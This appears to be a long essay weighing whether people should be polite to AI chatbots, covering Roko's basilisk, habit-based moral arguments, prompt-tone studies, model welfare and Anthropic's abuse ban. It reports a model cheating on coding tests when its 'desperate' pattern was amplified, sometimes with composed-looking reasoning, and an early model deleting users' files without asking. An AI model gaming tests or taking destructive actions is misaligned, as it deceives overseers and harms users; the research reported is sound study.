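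The basilisk and the joke are easy to confuse. In Junkee's *Why I Always Say Thank You To AI Chatbots*, a writer who has just learned about the basilisk resolves to keep thanking her Google Home for the weather forecast, and adds that if this isn't enough, "so be it". Thanking a device falls far short of Roko's standard. His AI punishes people for failing to help bring it into existence, and it demands all their spare money, not politeness. A separate "thank you" might even count against them, since answering it costs an AI company a little money.

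The joke assumes much less than Roko's basilisk does. It requires only an AI that keeps records and holds a grudge, whether or not anyone today can predict what that AI will do. The standard reply to the basilisk is that the AI would gain nothing by punishing people, but this does not refute the joke, because people with grudges often take revenge even when they gain nothing. An AI that learned from human writing might pick up the same habit, and Sydney imitated it fairly well. But the AI would probably also learn what people hold grudges about, and very few people stay angry for decades because someone forgot to say please.

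## Other reasons to be polite, and the case against

A person can reject the insurance argument and still say please to a chatbot. The LessWrong user who started the discussion of manners toward digital assistants said please as a general policy, despite believing that the machines had no feelings. Talking to them had come to resemble talking to people, and the user didn't want to lose the habit of being considerate in such conversations or set an example of bossy speech, especially out loud.

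### Staying in practice

Sherry Turkle, a clinical psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that politeness toward AI is a sign of respect for oneself, not for the machine. She fears that people who get used to being crude and dictatorial with AI will start treating other people the same way without noticing.

Arnet traces this kind of argument to the 18th-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that only rational beings, such as humans, deserve moral consideration. Kant thought we still owe it to ourselves to treat animals well, because someone who ignores an animal's pain will find it easier to be callous toward humans. Arnet thinks the same concern applies to chatbots, since we make requests of them much as we do of people. But the comparison is imperfect, because someone who leaves "please" out of a request for a recipe probably doesn't have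 to ignore any sign of pain, as someone who kicks a dog does.

A May 2026 post on the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom makes a version of the argument that is mostly about anger. It draws on Aristotle, who thought that actions form habits, and Confucius, who thought that etiquette trains people to be less self-centred. According to the post, one outburst at ChatGPT hurts nobody and is nothing to feel guilty about, but a habit of outbursts might make someone an angrier person, which would hurt other people.

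Violent video games are a counterexample, since no link to real violence has been established despite decades of alarm. The post concedes this but notes some evidence that the games lead to milder aggression, such as aggressive language. It also argues that players act as characters in an invented world, whereas people talk to ChatGPT as themselves, about their real lives, and often in the words they would use with a colleague.

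Rudeness to machines could plausibly spread to people, but evidence that it does is hard to find. Scientific American cites only complaints from parents whose children bark at Siri and Alexa. Cambridge Blog's *Rudeness Without Reckoning* (2025) says only that the way its author talks to AI "might subtly influence" how he talks to people. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on politeness and AI. The closest study it describes is an experiment by Lazebnik and colleagues with 1,684 participants, which found that people's politeness fades faster over a session with an AI than over one with a human. The experiment didn't test how participants treated anyone afterwards. If anything, it suggests that people can keep separate manners for machines and people. Mehta and colleagues also cite a review by Ribino, who warns that rudeness to machines may come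 to seem normal, particularly to children, and calls for more research.

A simpler reason to be polite is that the chatbot may be a human. Autumn Edwards, a professor of communication at Western Michigan University, told Scientific American that companies sometimes hire people to pose as chatbots, because customers demand less of a machine. Some of these workers have reported "pretty horrific psychological effects" from what customers said to them.

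### Does "please" get better answers?

In 2024 researchers at Waseda University and the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project found that polite requests could get better answers from language models, while excessive flattery could make the answers worse. They recommended "moderate politeness". Nathan Bos, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, suggested to Scientific American that politeness may help because "please" signals that a request is coming. He said a courteous tone may also steer the model toward patterns it learned from the more courteous and credible parts of the internet, while a snarky one may steer it toward arguments on Reddit.

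Later results are much less tidy. In April 2026 Mehta and colleagues published a test of five models in English, Hindi and Spanish. For each language they wrote 100 prompts in each of five tones, and they gave every prompt to every model three times: with no earlier conversation, after a polite one and after a rude one. Software scored the 22,500 answers from 0 to 1. The table averages the published scores across the five models.

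| Tone | Example | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | "Could you please help me understand how quantum entanglement works?" | 0.595 | 0.511 | 0.503 |
| Deferential | "I am sorry to bother you, but could you explain...?" | 0.598 | **0.547** | 0.522 |
| Challenging | "Seriously? You don't already know...? Explain it." | 0.599 | 0.517 | **0.589** |
| Condescending | "You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement, but explain it anyway." | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.552 |
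| Plain command | "Explain quantum entanglement." | **0.628** | 0.530 | 0.544 |

In English, the plain command did best and the friendly request did worst, slightly behind the condescending one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only model that scored highest in English with the friendly request. The deferential request did best in Hindi and the impatient challenge in Spanish.

The paper nevertheless reports that polite prompts improve answers by up to 11%. That figure seems to reflect the tone of the earlier conversation, not the wording of the request. In English, Llama 3 scored 0.639 after a polite conversation and 0.578 after a rude one, a difference of 10.6%. This was the largest such gap among the five models in English. The average gap was under 6% in English and under 1% in Hindi and Spanish.

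Even these differences may not matter much to someone who wants a correct answer, because the score combines eight automatic measures, including grammar, conciseness and readability, and none of them checks whether the answer is true. The models are also old. Earlier studies that Mehta and colleagues describe found conflicting effects on length. Quan and Chen found that ChatGPT gave shorter answers to impolite prompts, while Elsweiler and colleagues, who simulated 18,000 conversations about cooking, found that impolite users got wordy ones.

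Rude requests may also do badly because they are vague. Cambridge Blog gives the example of "Do it over", which doesn't tell a chatbot what was wrong the first time. Adding "please" would make the request more polite but wouldn't supply that information.

### Desperation and cheating

Some people cite research on emotions in language models as a better reason to be nice. For Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. They then fed the stories back to the model and recorded the patterns of internal activity that went with each emotion. This let them watch for the patterns while the model worked, and strengthen or weaken them directly.

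In one test the model had to write code to meet requirements that it couldn't honestly satisfy. The pattern for "desperate" grew stronger with each failed attempt and peaked as the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the problem. To check whether the pattern caused the cheating, the researchers artificially strengthened it across a set of similar tasks. The model cheated more often, and it cheated less when they strengthened the pattern for "calm" instead. With "desperate" strengthened, the model sometimes cheated while its reasoning looked perfectly composed, so a user couldn't have detected the problem from its tone.

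Platformer's *The scientific case for being nice to your chatbot* presents this as support for encouraging chatbots. But the researchers changed the model's internal activity, not how politely users wrote to it. In the coding task, the "desperate" pattern rose because the tests kept failing, and nobody had been rude. The experiments don't show that "please" makes a model calmer, or that leaving it out makes a model desperate. They also don't show that Claude has feelings. Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic team that studies what it calls model psychiatry, told Platformer that people might think the paper had shown this, "and we really haven't shown that."

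What users write can affect some models. Platformer describes an experiment in which researchers gave models an impossible number puzzle and told them eight times that their answer was wrong. Google's Gemma 3 27B produced highly frustrated replies more than 70% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash more than 20%, while the models from other companies did so less than 1% of the time. Here too the cause was repeated failure and rejection, which even a polite user could inflict.

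In Lindsey's experience, a bit of encouragement helps Claude, because coding models sometimes give up too early, though he calls this anecdotal. Duncan Haldane, who co-founded a chip company, had a similar experience with Gemini, which deleted the code it had written and suggested he use another chatbot. He told it that it had done well so far and was OK "even when things are hard", and it finished the job. It might also have finished if he had just told it to try again.

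Making a model more cheerful can also make it behave worse. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos sometimes deleted users' files without asking. When researchers strengthened its patterns for positive emotions, it became more likely to do something destructive. When they strengthened the negative ones, it was more likely to stop and consider whether it should. Lindsey guesses that negative emotions in the model are associated with caution. So even if saying "please" could change a model's mood, it's unclear which mood a user should aim for.

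### Can anyone wrong a chatbot?

If chatbots were moral patients, beings whose treatment matters morally for their own sake, people would have a reason to treat them decently even if the chatbots forgot everything and no future AI ever checked how they had been treated. A moral patient doesn't have to be able to act morally itself. Newborn babies and animals are the usual examples. We don't blame a baby for keeping us awake, but it would be wrong to hurt it.

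Arnet doesn't think today's chatbots qualify, because experts say they have no consciousness and can't suffer. Some people at Anthropic are less sure. Goa (2026) reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* that company researcher Kyle Fish put the chance that Claude is conscious at 15% in 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.6's own estimate is 15–20%. The model's estimate is weak evidence, since it learned to talk about consciousness from people who have it.

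One LessWrong user argued that nobody can be sure a chatbot has no feelings, so it is better to err on the side of politeness. Unlike the insurance argument, this one is unselfish. But it also requires a reason to think that leaving out "please" would hurt a chatbot that had feelings, and a being that may differ from us in almost every other way might not share our views on manners. Insults and deliberate torment are more natural concerns.

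Anthropic's precautions deal with treatment of that kind. In August 2025 it gave two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end a conversation, as part of what it called exploratory work on "potential model welfare". Roth reports in *Claude AI will end ‘persistently harmful or abusive user interactions’* that the company said the models had shown "apparent distress" in such conversations. Claude is supposed to end a conversation only as a last resort, after it has refused several times and failed to change the subject. It is not supposed to leave if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or someone else. Anthropic expected the vast majority of users never to see this happen, and Goa reports that the company has published no figures on how often it does.

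Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, listed abusive behaviour toward its models among the reasons for changing the policy. Since 12 November, the policy has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward them. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the ban covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in fiction, and testing or research on the models are exempt.

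The ban relies on Claude's existing ability to end extreme conversations in the Claude.ai app and in the programming tool Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026). So mistreating a chatbot now has a consequence, but it comes from a company rather than a future AI, and losing a conversation is much milder than losing 40 years of life. The rule doesn't require users to say "please", and nearly all of Claude's users comply with it, judging by how little rudeness the Stanford study found.

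Critics reject the idea that there is anyone to protect. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* mocks the company for being outraged by "the graphic horror of a chatbot typing 'Ow'". Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, and Pope Leo XIV have both rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. Goa makes the narrower complaint that Anthropic bans cruelty to Claude without saying what the ban protects. Uncertainty is a reasonable answer, because people can take precautions without knowing that the danger is real. Lindsey offers another defence of kindness, similar to Turkle's and Kant's. He told Platformer that behaving "kind of sociopathically" toward anything, animate or not, is probably bad for the person doing it.

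### The case against "please"

The LessWrong user who says please to digital assistants also gave a reason not to. Perhaps people should keep reminding themselves that these systems are tools and not peers, and politeness makes that harder. A reader of Love of All Wisdom avoids "please" and "thank you" because they contribute to the illusion that a thing is a person.

Schneier on Security's *Don’t Talk to People Like They’re Chatbots* (2024) points out that people credited even Eliza, a primitive chatbot from the 1960s, with intelligence and empathy, and warns that modern chatbots could lead society to see AI as human. This illusion can do harm. Arnet, who argues for courtesy, also mentions people who have lost themselves in delusional relationships with ChatGPT or trusted chatbots uncritically. He suggests that we may want separate norms for dealing with chatbots that don't encourage us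 to see them as human.

In September 2026 the British government seemed to take this side. *UK government tells staff to stop thanking AI chatbots* (Haslam, 2026) reported on draft guidance for civil servants. The guidance itself, the Government Digital Service's *Using AI ethically and sustainably*, is milder than the headline. It advises staff to use as few prompts as possible and adds in brackets, "you don't need to say thankyou". It bases this advice on the environment, not on the difference between people and machines. It also recommends smaller models, which would usually save more energy than skipping the thanks.

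Within days, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had the guidance changed because he thought it discouraged civil servants from using AI (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*). The new version put more emphasis on checking what the AI produces, which protects against misplaced trust more directly than a ban on thanking it would.

Parents have made the objection more personally. In November 2026, WNYC's *Should You Be Polite to Robots?* invited listeners to respond to a New York Magazine essay by a mother who had discouraged her daughter from treating chatbots with kindness. In *Making up machine rules*, Fisher describes chasing her children down the sidewalk, shrieking "Don't talk to it!" as they greeted passing robots. Her six-year-old obeys, but her four-year-old now delights in greeting them. Fisher admits she struggles to turn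 her worries into an airtight argument.

These mothers want the opposite of what Google and Amazon encouraged in 2018, when people feared that children would be too rude to machines. Both fears could be justified, since a child might get used to ordering one device around and make a friend of another. The second danger is probably greater with chatbots that talk like people. *Are AI Chatbots Safe for Kids?*, a guide for parents, warns that such chatbots can seem like a trusted friend, especially to children and teenagers, who are more prone to magical thinking.

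Whether "please" causes the confusion is less clear. Joanne Jang of OpenAI wrote in 2025 that many people are polite to ChatGPT because kindness is important to them, not because they misunderstand how it works. Reece (2025), who quotes her, is sure chatbots don't care about his typing errors, but he corrects them anyway because being careless there would feel like compromising all his writing. The British polling by Ipsos also supports Jang, since far more people were polite to AI than believed it could feel emotion.

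One small experiment connects politeness with the illusion that chatbots are conscious. Hu and colleagues, as summarised by Mehta and colleagues, had 25 university students use ChatGPT by text and by voice. The students were more polite when using voice and also rated the chatbot as more conscious. But the voice could have caused both effects, in which case giving up "please" would not weaken the illusion.

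Turkle also blames design in her more recent book, *Artificial Intimacy*, where she argues that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception" (quoted in The Common Reader's *Artificial Intimacy*). This fits with her defence of politeness, because a user can be polite to a chatbot and still object to the company that makes it talk like a person. Anthropic, which has given its own product a human name, accepts that attributing human emotions to models can lead to misplaced trust and over-attachment. But it argues that refusing all such comparisons has a drawback too, because words like "desperate" help researchers predict when a model will cheat.

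The reader who won't say please to chatbots isn't rude to them either. Love of All Wisdom's author replied that this was a helpful distinction, because his argument was a reason to avoid abusing AI but didn't imply that anyone should add "please" and "thank you". Most of the conversations in the Stanford study were also neither polite nor rude.
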